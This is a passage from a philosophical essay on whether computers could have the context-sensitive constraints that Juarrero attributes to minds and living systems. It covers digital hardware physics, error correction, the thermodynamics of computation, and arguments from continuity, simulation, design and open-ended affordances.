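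His principle requires ranking things by perfection, which many philosophers would not accept. Jeffreys argues that Murphy cannot reject such a ranking, because she calls mental properties "higher" and, as a Christian theologian, presumably thinks that God is more perfect than creatures. This is a fair point about her theology, but it does not show that organized matter cannot think. Murphy may use "higher" to mean only that a property belongs to a larger or more complex system. Jeffreys dismisses this reading because he doubts that every mental event is more complex than every event in a neuron.

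His demand for an explanation is harder to dismiss when it comes to consciousness. The theory of constraints can explain how a brain's organization affects what neurons do, but not why any of this should feel like something. Murphy and Brown's concession about qualia leaves that question open.

### A dilemma about machines

This debate has produced two readings of Juarrero's idea, which have different consequences for computers. A constraint may be only a form of organization that affects what the parts do, or it may be a further power that affects them in ways their physical properties and arrangement do not explain.

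The second reading could separate people from computers if brains had the power and computers did not. But its defenders would have to say whether physical closure still holds. Suppose that, according to physics, a neuron has a 30% chance of firing, given conditions that include its connections and surroundings. If the power of the whole raises the chance to 60%, physical closure is false. Careful measurements could in principle detect the increase, but none of the cases above includes a measurement that does. If the chance stays at 30%, the power makes no difference to how likely the neuron is to fire. Bishop's own example is a heated fluid, so the power would not obviously be limited to living things, and anyone who attributes it to the fluid needs a reason to think that computers lack it.

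The first reading avoids these difficulties and fits Murphy's promise to respect physical closure, but it also makes computers hard to exclude. Potter and Mitchell use a computer to show that constraints are not mysterious. Engineers design its circuits to constrain the flow of electrons, and the design helps determine what the machine does without breaking any law of physics. *Quantifying emergent complexity* points out that not every grouping of a computer's components matters, since a random grouping of its logic gates would describe its workings badly. The same is true of a random grouping of neurons.

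Constraints are no evidence of a mind, as the knee joint shows, so looking for them will not tell people and computers apart.

Winning and Bechtel say that train switches and steam engines have constraints too. They do see an important difference between organisms and machines, which is that an organism has to obtain its own energy and use some of it to build, repair and control itself, while most machines depend on people to charge their batteries or plug them in.

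Requiring minds to maintain themselves would not help against Kim's argument, because a constraint that a cell repairs is just as physical as one that a technician repairs.

Murphy and Brown's definition of a mechanism does not settle the matter either. According to Clark, they would object to calling people mechanisms because they define a mechanism as something that cannot modify itself or adapt its behavior to its surroundings for a purpose. But by that definition, a computer that could do these things would not be a mechanism.

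## Clocks, discrete states and error correction as physical processes

If a constraint is a way matter is organized, a computer's constraints must be in its hardware, whatever program it is running. Each wire in a chip has a voltage, which varies continuously and fluctuates because of heat. Engineers rely on the *digital abstraction*, which treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1. The lecture notes for MIT's *6.012 Electronic Devices and Circuits* (2000) leave the range in between undefined. The abstraction works only because the circuits keep driving voltages out of that middle range, which takes energy.

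### Two inverters in a ring

An *inverter* is a circuit that turns a high voltage into a low one and a low voltage into a high one. Two inverters can form a ring in which each one's output is the other's input. If the first output is high, the second is low, which keeps the first high. The opposite arrangement is just as stable, so the ring, called a *latch*, can store one bit. *The Cross-Coupled Pair* (2014) traces the design to two independent papers published within four days of each other in June 1919, when engineers used vacuum tubes. Almost every modern processor contains latches of this kind.

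A simple model shows how the latch works. Let *x* be the first inverter's output, scaled so that 0 is the midpoint and the power supply limits it to values between −1 and 1. One trip around the ring changes it by the rule

*x*ₙ₊₁ = tanh(2*x*ₙ)

The function tanh hardly changes small numbers, but it levels off at 1 and −1. The ring therefore roughly doubles a small voltage, while the supply limits a large one. Starting from 0.1, the rule gives 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96, where it stays. Starting from −0.1, it gives the negatives of these numbers. A latch that started at exactly 0 would remain there, but even a tiny disturbance would send it toward 0.96 or −0.96.

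The two stable values, about 0.96 and −0.96, are attractors. A small disturbance near either one shrinks to about a sixth of its size on each trip. If noise knocks the voltage from 0.96 down to 0.3, the next three trips raise it to 0.54, 0.79 and 0.92. Noise would have to carry the voltage past 0 to flip the bit.

The 2 in the rule stands for amplification, which depends on the power supply. If it were 0.5, every starting value would shrink toward 0 and the latch could not store anything. *Reliability and entropy production in non-equilibrium electronic memories* (Freitas, Proesmans and Esposito, 2021) reports the same change in a realistic model of the circuit, which has one steady state below a critical supply voltage and two above it. *Dissipation-Reliability Tradeoff for Stochastic CMOS Bits in Series* (Murphy, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026) gives a critical voltage of about 36 millivolts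 for ideal transistors at room temperature. Ordinary logic runs at 700 to 1,000 millivolts.

Heated water goes through the same kind of transition when it starts to form convection rolls. If the amplification *g* is only slightly above 1, each trip around the ring changes a small *x* by about (*g* − 1)*x* − *x*³/3. Apart from the factor of 3, this is the equation for the strength of a roll, with *g* − 1 in place of ε. The latch's two states correspond to the roll's two directions of rotation.

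Like the rolls, the stored bit needs a constant flow of energy. In the model by Freitas and colleagues, current flows through both inverters and gives off heat even while the bit stays the same. *Stochastic thermodynamic bounds on logical circuit operation* (2022) notes that the two stable states disappear without a supply voltage. *Macroscopic Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2023) therefore calls the stored bit a "dissipative logical state," and it fits Prigogine's definition of a dissipative structure. Freitas and colleagues also calculate that when the latch gives off heat at a high rate, its error rate falls exponentially with the square of that rate.

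Not every stored bit is like this. A computer's main memory usually holds each bit as charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks away unless another circuit refreshes it, as Chen and Limmer (2026) explain in *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory*. A flash drive keeps its bits for years with the power off, which makes it more like a snow crystal than a convection cell.

Latches can also stabilize one another. Cathryn Murphy and colleagues modeled a chain of them running at very low voltage, in which neighbors share a connection and the whole chain stores a single bit. Longer chains made errors less often, which they attribute to "natural error correction" from the correlations between units. When the chain did flip, the flip apparently began in one place and spread. The effect resembles Juarrero's example of heart cells. Raising the voltage is the better engineering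 choice, however, because it achieves the same stability with less heat.

### What the clock does

A computer's *clock* is a circuit whose voltage alternates between low and high at a steady rate. In Nvidia's H100 processor, it completes 1.83 billion cycles a second. Light travels only 16 centimeters in one cycle, as Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*.

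Between clock ticks, voltages all over the chip change and settle at different times. Suppose a simple circuit adds 7 and 1, which in binary are 0111 and 0001. Each column needs the carry from the column to its right, which takes time to arrive, so the output passes through 0110, 0100 and 0000 before it settles on 1000, which is 8. The latches store the output only when the clock ticks, and engineers make the clock slow enough for the slowest signal to settle first. The next step of the program therefore starts from 8, and the passing values of 6, 4 and 0 have no effect on it.

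A computer's discrete steps are thus moments at which its circuits use the result of a continuous process. The timing occasionally fails when a signal from outside changes just as a latch takes it in. The latch may then start very close to its unstable midpoint, which Greaves, in *Metastability Theory*, compares to a pencil balancing on a razor blade. In the tanh model, a latch that starts at one millionth needs about 17 more trips around the ring than one that starts at 0.1. If the latch has not settled by the next tick, noise helps determine whether later circuits treat the signal as 0 or 1, according to course notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC).

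Like a steam engine's governor, the clock acts on distant parts of the chip from outside them, keeping them in step. But digital machines do not need a central clock, and engineers have built digital chips in which each circuit instead signals to the next when it has finished.

### Noise margins and error-correcting codes

A *logic gate* is a circuit, such as an inverter, that computes an output bit from one or more input bits. Suppose a gate treats any input below 0.3 volts as 0 and any input above 0.7 volts as 1, while its output is always below 0.1 or above 0.9. A 0 can pick up 0.2 volts of noise on the way to the next gate and still count as 0. This 0.2-volt allowance is the *noise margin*. MIT OpenCourseWare's lesson on the subject derives the noise margin from the requirement that each gate's output be slightly better than the input it accepted.

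Without such restoration, noise accumulates. If each stage in a chain of analog amplifiers added a random error of about 0.01 volts, the total error after 1,000 stages would typically be about 0.3 volts. In a digital chain, each gate removes the error before the next one adds its own.

Sometimes a disturbance is too large for the margin, as when a particle of radiation hits a memory cell and flips its bit. An *error-correcting code* can repair this by storing extra bits. The mathematician Richard Hamming published the best-known small code in 1950. It protects four bits of data with three check bits, in positions 1, 2 and 4 of a seven-bit word. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in its group even:

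- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

To store the data 1011, the computer puts those bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and works out the check bits. Suppose the bit in position 6 then flips:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | check | check | data | check | data | data | data |
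| Stored word | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the flip | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first group still has an even number of 1s, but the second now has three and the third has one. Checks 2 and 4 have failed, and 2 + 4 = 6, so the computer flips the bit in position 6 back. The sum always gives the right position when only one bit is wrong. If two bits flip, the method fails. For instance, errors in positions 1 and 2 would lead the computer to flip the bit in position 3, which was correct.

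In Juarrero's terms, the code creates a landscape with 16 valleys. Of the 128 possible seven-bit words, 16 are valid, and each of the others is one bit flip away from exactly one valid word. The repair therefore maps eight words, the valid one and its seven neighbours, to the same valid word, just as the latch brings many voltages to 0.96.

The code is also a context-sensitive constraint, of a kind that Gatlin's measures do not detect. If the data are random, each bit is 0 half the time, and knowing any two bits of a word does not help predict a third, so *D*₁ and *D*₂ are both zero. Yet any three bits in a check's group determine the fourth, and this dependence makes the repair possible.

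### The energy cost of a bit

Resetting a latch to 0 takes it from either of two states to a single one, so afterward nobody can tell from the latch which state it was in before. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that an operation like this must release heat, however well engineers design the circuit. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) gives the general rule. If *n* equally likely states lead to *m* equally likely states, the minimum heat is

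*Q* = *kT* ln(*n*/*m*)

where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Erasing one bit therefore costs at least *kT* ln 2, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Repairing a Hamming word would cost at least three times as much if all eight words leading to the same valid one were equally likely.

Real chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Ho and colleagues put the energy to switch a logic gate at between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, about 35,000 to 35 million times that minimum. In *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, Loss (2026) estimates that a three-bit operation using 16 transistors at their lowest practical energy takes 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about 56,000 times the minimum. Scientific American's *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits* gives a figure of only a few thousand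 times the minimum, which matches Loss's estimate for a single transistor.

Chips need some of the excess energy to be reliable. The chance that heat will carry an electron over an energy barrier falls exponentially with the barrier's height. It is one half for a barrier of *kT* ln 2 and about one in ten trillion for a barrier of 30*kT*. Thermal noise therefore sets the practical limit for ordinary chips, as Frank and Edwards (2023) explain in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*. Much of the rest of the energy charges wires and other components and is then lost as heat.

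Engineers can recover some of this energy. A test chip described in Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (2026) calculates that a device at 4.2 degrees above absolute zero could change a bit using less than ten times Landauer's minimum energy at that temperature. In principle, computation that never discards information has no minimum energy requirement, and Loss proposes a gate that might use less than *kT* ln 2. Computation as such therefore does not require the heavy flow of energy seen in present chips. But even an ideal reversible computer would need energy to correct random errors, because the repair discards the record of what went wrong.

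Brains are no closer to Landauer's limit. Frank and Edwards estimate, from figures they call very rough, that each firing of a synapse, a connection between neurons, uses about 29 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. That is around ten million times the limit at body temperature. The H100 uses about nine times as much energy for one simple arithmetic operation as a synapse uses to fire once.

### Noise in circuits and in intentions

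For Juarrero, a system far from equilibrium reorganizes around a random fluctuation that it has amplified. Random molecular motion can determine which way a convection roll turns, for example. In a working chip, latches, clocks, noise margins and error-correcting codes stop small fluctuations from growing, so the same kind of motion almost never changes a bit and doesn't start a new pattern. One could argue from this that digital computers lack something essential to self-organization.

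But she does not want this to happen all the time. She writes that intentions "must be robust enough to withstand the mischief of noise and equivocation." In information theory, noise is whatever reaches the receiver that the source did not send, and equivocation is whatever the source sent that gets lost. Someone who means to wave should not end up saluting because a few neurons misfired. Engineers use error-correcting codes to solve the same problem, so it would be odd for her to count them against a computer. She also says that between major changes, a self-organizing system damps its fluctuations, as a latch at 0.96 does.

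The more serious difference is that the design of digital hardware keeps it away from major turning points once it is running. Each latch does go through one when somebody switches on the power. It starts near its midpoint and falls to one side, usually because its transistors do not match perfectly, but sometimes because of thermal noise. Engineers use evenly balanced latches to generate random numbers. The organization of the circuit does not change, whereas Juarrero's examples include an alcoholic who turns their life around.

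Hardware suppresses variations within a bit, but not the effects of changing the bit's value. One wrong character in a password can keep somebody out of an account. A program that reads random bits from a noisy latch can turn a microscopic fluctuation into a large difference in what the computer does. How the circuits behave does not settle whether a program can reorganize itself in Juarrero's sense.

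She also explains robustness differently. In her view, organisms withstand noise partly because their levels "leak" into one another, so that no level works in isolation. Chip designers, by contrast, try to prevent such leaks so that programmers can ignore the voltages. But living things also use methods much closer to the engineers'.

### Thresholds and repair in living things

A resting neuron has a voltage of about −70 millivolts across its membrane. Signals that raise it by a few millivolts usually fade. But if the voltage reaches a threshold of about −55 millivolts, the feedback between it and the membrane's channels becomes strong enough to make the neuron fire. The resulting pulse is about the same size whether the input just reached the threshold or went well past it. The nerve fiber renews the pulse along the way, as a chain of gates renews a bit.

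Two similarities weaken the contrast that Barbour and Bjork drew between continuous neurons and digital computers. Voltages vary continuously in both, and both use amplification to produce a standard signal. Neurons are still much less digital than gates, because the timing of their pulses can vary continuously and no central clock corrects it. Many synapses are also unreliable, so a pulse that arrives at one may not affect the next cell. Brains work with such unreliable parts, but a chip made of them would need heavy error correction to be useful.

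DNA is closer to a digital memory. Its bases are discrete symbols, and cells repair mistakes in copying them. The enzyme that copies DNA inserts a wrong base about once in every 100,000. It removes most of these mistakes as it goes, and other enzymes then fix most of the rest, leaving about one error per billion bases, or even fewer errors. A human cell copies some six billion pairs of bases before it divides, so repair reduces tens of thousands of errors to a few.

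The method relies on redundancy, as Hamming's does. Each strand of DNA determines what the other should be, so a mismatch indicates an error. But with only two copies, the mismatch does not show which strand is wrong. *E. coli* solves this by adding chemical tags to its DNA some time after copying. A new strand does not have them yet, so the repair enzymes correct the untagged strand.

Life depends on thresholds and error repair, so having them cannot disqualify a computer. Cells leave a few errors uncorrected, and evolution needs some of them, but a person's decision to wink does not depend on a mutation.

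### Which conditions a chip meets

A running chip clearly meets three of the conditions that distinguished convection cells, flames and organisms. It needs a supply of energy, its parts affect one another's behavior, and its past affects its present. A latch satisfies the last condition better than a convection cell does, since engineers can set it to either state and rely on it to stay there.

Many computers partly maintain themselves by refreshing their memory, repairing flipped bits and slowing their clocks when they get too hot. These activities help preserve the data and the chip, but they do not obtain the computer's electricity, whereas a candle flame melts the wax that fuels it.

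A chip does not have constraint closure. The pair of voltages in a latch resembles closure on a tiny scale, since each controls the current that maintains the other, but both depend on transistors and wires that neither voltage makes or repairs. A factory built those parts before the chip first ran, and technicians replace the chip when it fails. Some memory chips can replace a worn-out row of cells with a spare, but the factory made the spares too, and the chip cannot make more.

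## Arguments over whether a program can have such constraints

People who ask whether a computer could think usually mean the program it runs more than its chips. Juarrero contrasts self-organizing systems with algorithms, and some philosophers and biologists go further, arguing that no program could do what a living mind does.

### What Juarrero says about algorithms

The contrast in Juarrero's 2000 article is about explanation. Many twentieth-century philosophers accepted the *covering-law model*, in which explaining an event means deducing it from a law of nature and the conditions beforehand. Astronomers can explain an eclipse this way. Juarrero thinks the model works for simple, isolated systems but not for human actions, and she groups algorithms with laws and deductions. To explain an action, she says, people have to interpret it as they would a text, understanding the parts and the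 whole in terms of each other. For example, someone who hears that a friend walked out of a meeting may consider whether this fits the friend's past behavior.

One can accept all of this and still believe that a computer could act for reasons. If a computer did, people would have to interpret its actions too.

Her strongest remark about algorithms is that major turning points "embody essentially incompressible information." She means that no law or algorithm shorter than the process itself can capture what happened. That does not prevent a computer from carrying out the process. Most sequences of coin tosses are incompressible too. Of all the possible sequences of a thousand tosses, fewer than one in 500 could come from a program at least ten bits shorter than the sequence, because there are not enough short programs. Any computer can still store and print all thousand results.

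Juarrero even thinks that simulations explain turning points better than stories do. Like plays, they let people watch the tensions build up.

Her later work does not draw a firm line either. In passages that a BookWyrm user named uh copied from her 2023 book, she says that recursion, a constraint that programmers also use, "blurs the distinction between parts and wholes." In *Context Matters, an Introduction*, which covers the same ground as her 2025 book *Why Context Matters*, Juarrero (2024) argues against academic philosophers and still counts nonliving things such as lasers among the wholes with new powers.

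Juarrero came closest to answering the question about computers in September 2023, on the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired. In the episode, *BI 174 Alicia Juarrero*, she said that current AI lacked several kinds of context: information from a body, a sense of how things had changed over time, and a social life beyond what people's language revealed. She then imagined a machine with sight and hearing that people would raise like a child, and wondered whether this could replace eons of evolution. When the host said that AI had no constraint closure, she replied that it had none "now," and that the question was what was possible in principle. She also suggested that a system built to assist a neurologist might not need everything a living thing has, such as emotions.

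Juarrero therefore leaves the possibility open. The case against it depends on four other arguments, about continuity, simulation, design and openness.

### Two governors for a steam engine

The philosopher Tim van Gelder gave the best-known argument from continuity in his 1995 article "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" He compared two ways of keeping a steam engine at a constant speed while its load and steam pressure vary. One is a device that follows an algorithm:

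1. Measure the engine's speed.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure and calculate how far to turn the valve.
4. Turn the valve and go back to step 1.

The other is the pair of spinning weights that James Watt used in the eighteenth century. Let θ be the angle between the weights' arms and the vertical, and ω the speed at which they spin. The angle changes according to the equation

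d²θ/dt² = ω² sin θ cos θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/dt

The first term is the tendency of the spinning arms to swing outward, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is friction. At a steady speed, arms of length *l* settle where cos θ = *g*/(*l*ω²). Arms 30 centimeters long settle at 34 degrees when they spin at 60 turns a minute, and at 47 degrees when they spin at 66. The higher the arms rise, the less steam gets through the valve.

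The speed affects the angle and the angle affects the speed at every moment, a relation van Gelder calls *coupling*. He describes the whole operation as "smooth and continuous" and thinks any division into steps would be arbitrary. He believes that minds work more like Watt's governor than like the step-by-step one. His argument has three premises:

- A computer manipulates symbols in separate steps.
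- Brains change continuously, with many parts affecting one another at once.
- This continuity matters to thinking.

Van Gelder concludes that thinking is not computation. An argument that computers cannot have context-sensitive constraints needs a further premise, that a machine working in steps cannot have the constraints that thinking requires.

Eliasmith (1996) explains in *The third contender* that van Gelder had to specify which dynamical systems he meant, because a running program is also a dynamical system. He chose systems with relatively few variables, which all change continuously and are closely linked to one another and to their surroundings.

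In *Attractive and In-Discrete* (2001), the philosopher and theoretical neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith attacks the third premise. Van Gelder and his colleague Robert Port had said that thinking is obviously continuous because it is a physical process. An arm has a position at every instant, and they believed the same must be true of a thought. Eliasmith answers that digital computers are physical too, so they are continuous in the same sense, and that what matters is whether brains use the continuity.

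According to Eliasmith, noise in the nervous system limits each nerve pulse to about 3 to 7 bits of information, enough to pick out one of 8 to 128 equally likely messages. Synapses often fail to release their chemical signals, the amounts they release vary, and nerve fibers add small timing errors. So although the exact time between two pulses could take infinitely many digits to write down, a digital machine can easily match the precision that this noise allows.

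In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that an idealized neural network with infinitely precise connection strengths could compute things no digital computer can. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that ordinary noise removes this advantage.

Eliasmith's reply is convincing about precision, but van Gelder also cared about timing. A governor that measures the engine's speed too rarely will fail. Suppose the valve changes the speed at a rate that would remove the last measured error in one second. After one second, a governor that takes 100 measurements a second reduces the error to 36.6% of its original size, while a continuous one reduces it to 36.8%. But a governor that measures only every two and a half seconds keeps correcting after the error is gone. If the engine starts 10 turns a minute too fast, it is 15 too slow at the next measurement and 22.5 too fast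 at the one after that.

A step-by-step governor therefore has to be fast enough for its engine, but it does not have to be continuous. Engineers now use digital controllers to govern many engines.

Juarrero's theory also gives little support to the idea that constraints require continuity. Her main examples, letters and playing cards, are discrete, and Gatlin's measures apply to sequences of separate symbols. Attractors can make even a continuous system behave discretely. Eliasmith cites the mathematician David Mumford's point that a system cannot fall partly into one attractor's valley and partly into another's. If concepts are attractors, they are closer to the yes-or-no categories of classical logic than van Gelder's allies want them to be.

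### A simulated ant colony

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave people drenched. By the same reasoning, a simulated brain would not think. Applied to constraints, the argument is that a program only calculates what a system would do, so it describes the system's constraints without having them. In an ant colony, for example, the constraints come from ants acting on one another, and a computer simulating the colony contains no ants.

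Murphy's example makes this easy to test. This Python program applies Johnson's hypothetical rule for when foragers go home:

```python
from numpy.random import poisson

outside = 100
while True:
    print(outside)
    meetings = poisson(outside / 20, size=outside)
    outside += 10 - sum(meetings > 3)
```

`outside` is the number of foragers that have left the nest. Each minute, the program gives every forager a random number of meetings, averaging one-twentieth of `outside`. It then sends home those with more than three meetings and adds ten new foragers. If `outside` starts at 100, it typically falls to about 37, rises through 42 and 45, and then fluctuates around 47. It settles at about the same level if it starts at 20.

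The program contains no ants, but one number in the computer's memory affects others. If somebody pauses the program and changes `outside` from 47 to 94, the simulated foragers have about twice as many meetings and most of them go home, so the total affects what happens to each item it counts. This is the same kind of test as taking a real ant out of the colony and putting it on a table.

So the simulation has a constraint, but it may not be the same one as the colony's. The philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to decide such cases in "A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition," written in 1993. He calls a property an *organizational invariant* if it depends only on the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts. Wetness and digestion depend on more than this pattern, so simulating them does not produce them. But if a computer's physical states affect one another in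 the same pattern as the original system's parts, the computer shares all the original's organizational invariants.

If a constraint is simply a way matter is organized, as Murphy's physicalism requires, it seems to be an organizational invariant. But Chalmers requires the computer's states to correspond to the parts in detail and to be able to respond correctly in situations that never arise. The seven-line program fails this test because its foragers affect one another only through the total, whereas real ants meet in pairs. A program that tracked each ant's position and every meeting would come much closer to passing.

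Chalmers believes that conscious experience is also an organizational invariant. He imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that affect their neighbors in exactly the same way, so the person's behavior would never change. If their experience gradually faded, they would sincerely describe bright colors while seeing only dull ones, even though their reasoning was unimpaired. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, but someone who finds it possible can reject his conclusion. The argument also matters less for constraints than for consciousness.

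One objection is that even a detailed simulation runs on hardware with the wrong pattern of causes. Thousands of real ants act at the same time, while an ordinary processor core updates simulated ants one by one, and every influence between them passes through the same few circuits. Graham Findlay and colleagues made this kind of objection in "Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness" (2024), using *integrated information theory*, which is meant to measure how far a system's parts constrain one another's past and future states. They analyzed a simple computer that perfectly simulated another small system and found that the two had very different structures of cause and effect.

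Chalmers can reply that a processor merely carries influence from one part of memory to another, as air carries a pheromone from one ant to the next. Changing one ant's record would still change what happened to another's. Anyone who defines a constraint as something that makes a difference should count this indirect influence as one. Findlay and colleagues require a particular kind of physical interaction, so their conclusion is no better supported than the theory behind that requirement.

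### Who makes the rules

The argument from external design starts from Juarrero's contrast between systems that regulate themselves and devices that need an external governor. An organism produces its constraints through its own activity, but a programmer writes a program's rules. If rules from outside cannot be a system's own constraints, then a program has no constraints of its own.

*Cellular automata*, which are grids of cells that all follow the same rule, make the second step doubtful. The most famous is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented around 1970. Each cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbors. At each step, a live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbors are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. Every other cell dies or stays dead.

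A pattern called the glider consists of five live cells:

```
. # .
. . #
# # #
```

After four steps, the same shape reappears one cell lower and one cell to the right. The rules contain nothing about gliders or movement. Richard Guy, a colleague of Conway's, discovered the glider while the group was tracking a different five-cell pattern, which takes 1,103 steps to settle down and sends out six gliders along the way.

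Conway wrote the rule for the cells, but he did not design everything it produces. The rule did not come from the patterns it produces, just as the laws of physics did not come from organisms.

It is less clear that a glider constrains its cells. Anyone who knows the states of a cell and its neighbors can work out the cell's next state without knowing about gliders. A reductionist would make the same argument about the molecules in a convection roll. A glider is also fragile, because one extra live cell in the wrong place can destroy it. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer has used gliders as a toy model of self-production, since each arrangement of live cells gives rise to the next. But constraints as Montévil and Mossio define them must stay the same throughout the process they affect, and a glider's cells keep changing.

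Some programs also rewrite their own instructions while they run, which is possible because a computer can store instructions in the same memory as data. In "Computational Life" (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues filled a computer's memory with more than 100,000 short strings of random symbols, and some of the symbols worked as instructions. They repeatedly joined two strings at random, ran them as one program that could overwrite itself, and then separated them. In many runs, strings that could copy themselves appeared and took over the population.

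The researchers did not write these copying programs or reward strings for copying, but they chose a language with instructions for copying single symbols and supplied the machine that ran it. The first living things likewise started with molecules that could react. The experiment resembles the selection Juarrero describes in autocatalytic loops.

The weakest step is the last, the claim that rules from outside a system cannot be its own constraints. People inherit their genes and learn their native language from others. If an outside origin disqualified a constraint, English grammar would not constrain what English speakers say. Murphy and Brown could not accept that conclusion, since they believe culture scaffolds the mind.

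Juarrero says that a complex system's attractors "continue to be modified" by its interactions with its surroundings. This is a better test than who wrote the system's rules. A program that never changes and keeps no record of the past fails it, but one that rewrites itself in response to results can pass. An organism still differs from both kinds of program because it has constraint closure, but that difference does not depend on who wrote the rules.

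### Uses that nobody listed

"How Organisms Come to Know the World" (2022), by Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman, argues against artificial general intelligence on the grounds that organisms can do something algorithms cannot. According to the paper, an algorithm works within a set of possibilities that someone has defined in advance. Organisms keep discovering *affordances*, things that an object allows them to do, and no such set contains them all. Kauffman, a biologist, often uses the example of a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a can of paint or wedge a door shut. He points out that nobody could list all its uses, and that one use does not follow logically from another.

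Jaeger develops the argument in an essay where he calls artificial intelligence "algorithmic mimicry." An algorithm operates in what he calls a small world, where every problem is well defined, whereas organisms live in a large world and first have to work out what matters. Jaeger thinks organisms can do this because they make and maintain themselves, which gives them goals of their own, while somebody else sets an algorithm's target.

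A fixed set of states does not imply a fixed set of uses, and the argument confuses the two. A kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, which in principle are all fixed in advance, as are the possible arrangements of letters in a book. But nobody has listed everything the states could be used for, because that depends on what the computer is connected to and what is happening around it.

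An experiment from 2002 illustrates the difference. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to connect real transistors into circuits that would produce a regular oscillation. The algorithm tried random variations and kept those that scored best. Some successful circuits worked as radios instead of oscillators. They picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them, using the circuit board as an antenna, although nobody had programmed that possibility into the algorithm.

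Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could answer that the experimenters chose the goal and that the physical world provided the new possibility. Both points would be right, but the second applies equally to a crow that uses a twig to get food out of a hole, because the twig's stiffness also comes from the physical world.

The roboticist Joshua Bongard and the biologist Michael Levin think such arguments rely on an outdated idea of machines. In "Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines" (2021), they argue that machines no longer have to be predictable devices with one purpose and a human designer. In a 2023 paper, they add that the same piece of matter can perform several computations at once, depending on who is observing it. If so, even a machine's designer may not know everything it computes.

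Bongard had helped build an example in 2006 with Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson. Their four-legged robot moved its joints, compared the results with computer models of possible bodies, and used the best model to plan how to walk. After the researchers shortened one of its legs, it revised its model and found a different way to move. Jaeger could still object that the researchers had decided the robot should walk.

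A disagreement about goals remains, because an organism that finds no food dies, while the robot loses nothing by standing still. But a system can find unlisted uses without having anything to lose, as the radio circuits did.

The claim that the possibilities are open is also ambiguous. It may mean only that nobody can list or predict them, which is true of many computer programs. Or it may mean that physical laws, conditions and chance together do not settle what an organism will do. Kauffman defends something close to this stronger claim, arguing that no laws entail how the living world evolves. Murphy and Brown cannot use the stronger claim without giving up physical closure. Juarrero also says in her 2024 introduction that her top-down causes leave closure intact.

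### Whether brains have software

People can copy a program from one computer to another because engineers prevent most physical differences between the machines from affecting it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that the same is possible with brains. In "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism" (2025), he argues that a brain has no sharp division between what it does and what it is. Activity changes a neuron's structure and chemistry, which changes its later activity. If activity and structure depend on each other closely enough, a brain has no separate program to copy. Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive, though he does not claim to have proved it.

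Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru reached a related conclusion in their late 2025 paper "On biological and artificial consciousness." They accept that brains compute, but in an unusual way. Discrete events such as nerve pulses occur within continuous changes in voltage and chemistry. Processes at different scales shape one another, so no single scale counts as the software. A limited energy supply also affects how the brain is organized. They think a conscious machine might need a new kind of hardware, though they do not conclude that only living tissue could compute like this.

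There is good evidence that neurons affect one another in more ways than simple models include. In 2011, Costas Anastassiou, Christof Koch and colleagues reported that in slices of rat brain, weak electric fields like those neurons generate changed a cell's voltage by less than half a millivolt but still influenced when it fired. Nitric oxide, a gas that some neurons release, can pass through cell membranes to nearby cells. The philosopher Rosa Cao has used facts of this kind against Chalmers's thought experiment, arguing that a chip that did everything a neuron does would also have to release and respond to the right gases, and might end up very much like a neuron.

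These findings count against models that include only nerve pulses. A more detailed program could include the fields and the gas, so the findings don't rule out simulating the brain. But if those effects matter to thought, Chalmers's standard is harder to meet, because a machine would need states that correspond to them.

Some of the brain's physical details may not matter to thought. A mild fever changes the speed of chemical reactions throughout the brain, and most people with one can still do arithmetic. Juarrero makes a similar point about intentions, saying that any one of several neurological processes can carry out the same mental event and that it normally makes no difference which one does. That is hard to reconcile with the view that a thought cannot be separated from its exact physical medium. She does think the brain's levels "leak" into one another, but she says the same of artificial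 neural networks.

### Analog and neuromorphic hardware

An *analog computer* represents a number by a physical quantity that can vary continuously, such as a voltage. Engineers could build a circuit whose voltages obeyed the equation for Watt's governor, and it would solve the equation by running. *Neuromorphic* hardware imitates the organization of nervous systems and can be digital or analog. Intel's Loihi 2 chip is digital, but its artificial neurons exchange pulses without a central clock. In the BrainScaleS-2 system at Heidelberg University, voltages in analog circuits follow equations like those for a neuron's membrane, about a thousand times faster than in a brain.

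Hardware like BrainScaleS-2 avoids the argument from continuity. It also weakens the argument from simulation, because its artificial neurons are separate circuits that act on one another simultaneously instead of taking turns in one processor. Findlay and colleagues' objection would therefore have less force against it, depending on how engineers connected the circuits. But analog hardware does not answer the argument from design, since engineers still make the chip.

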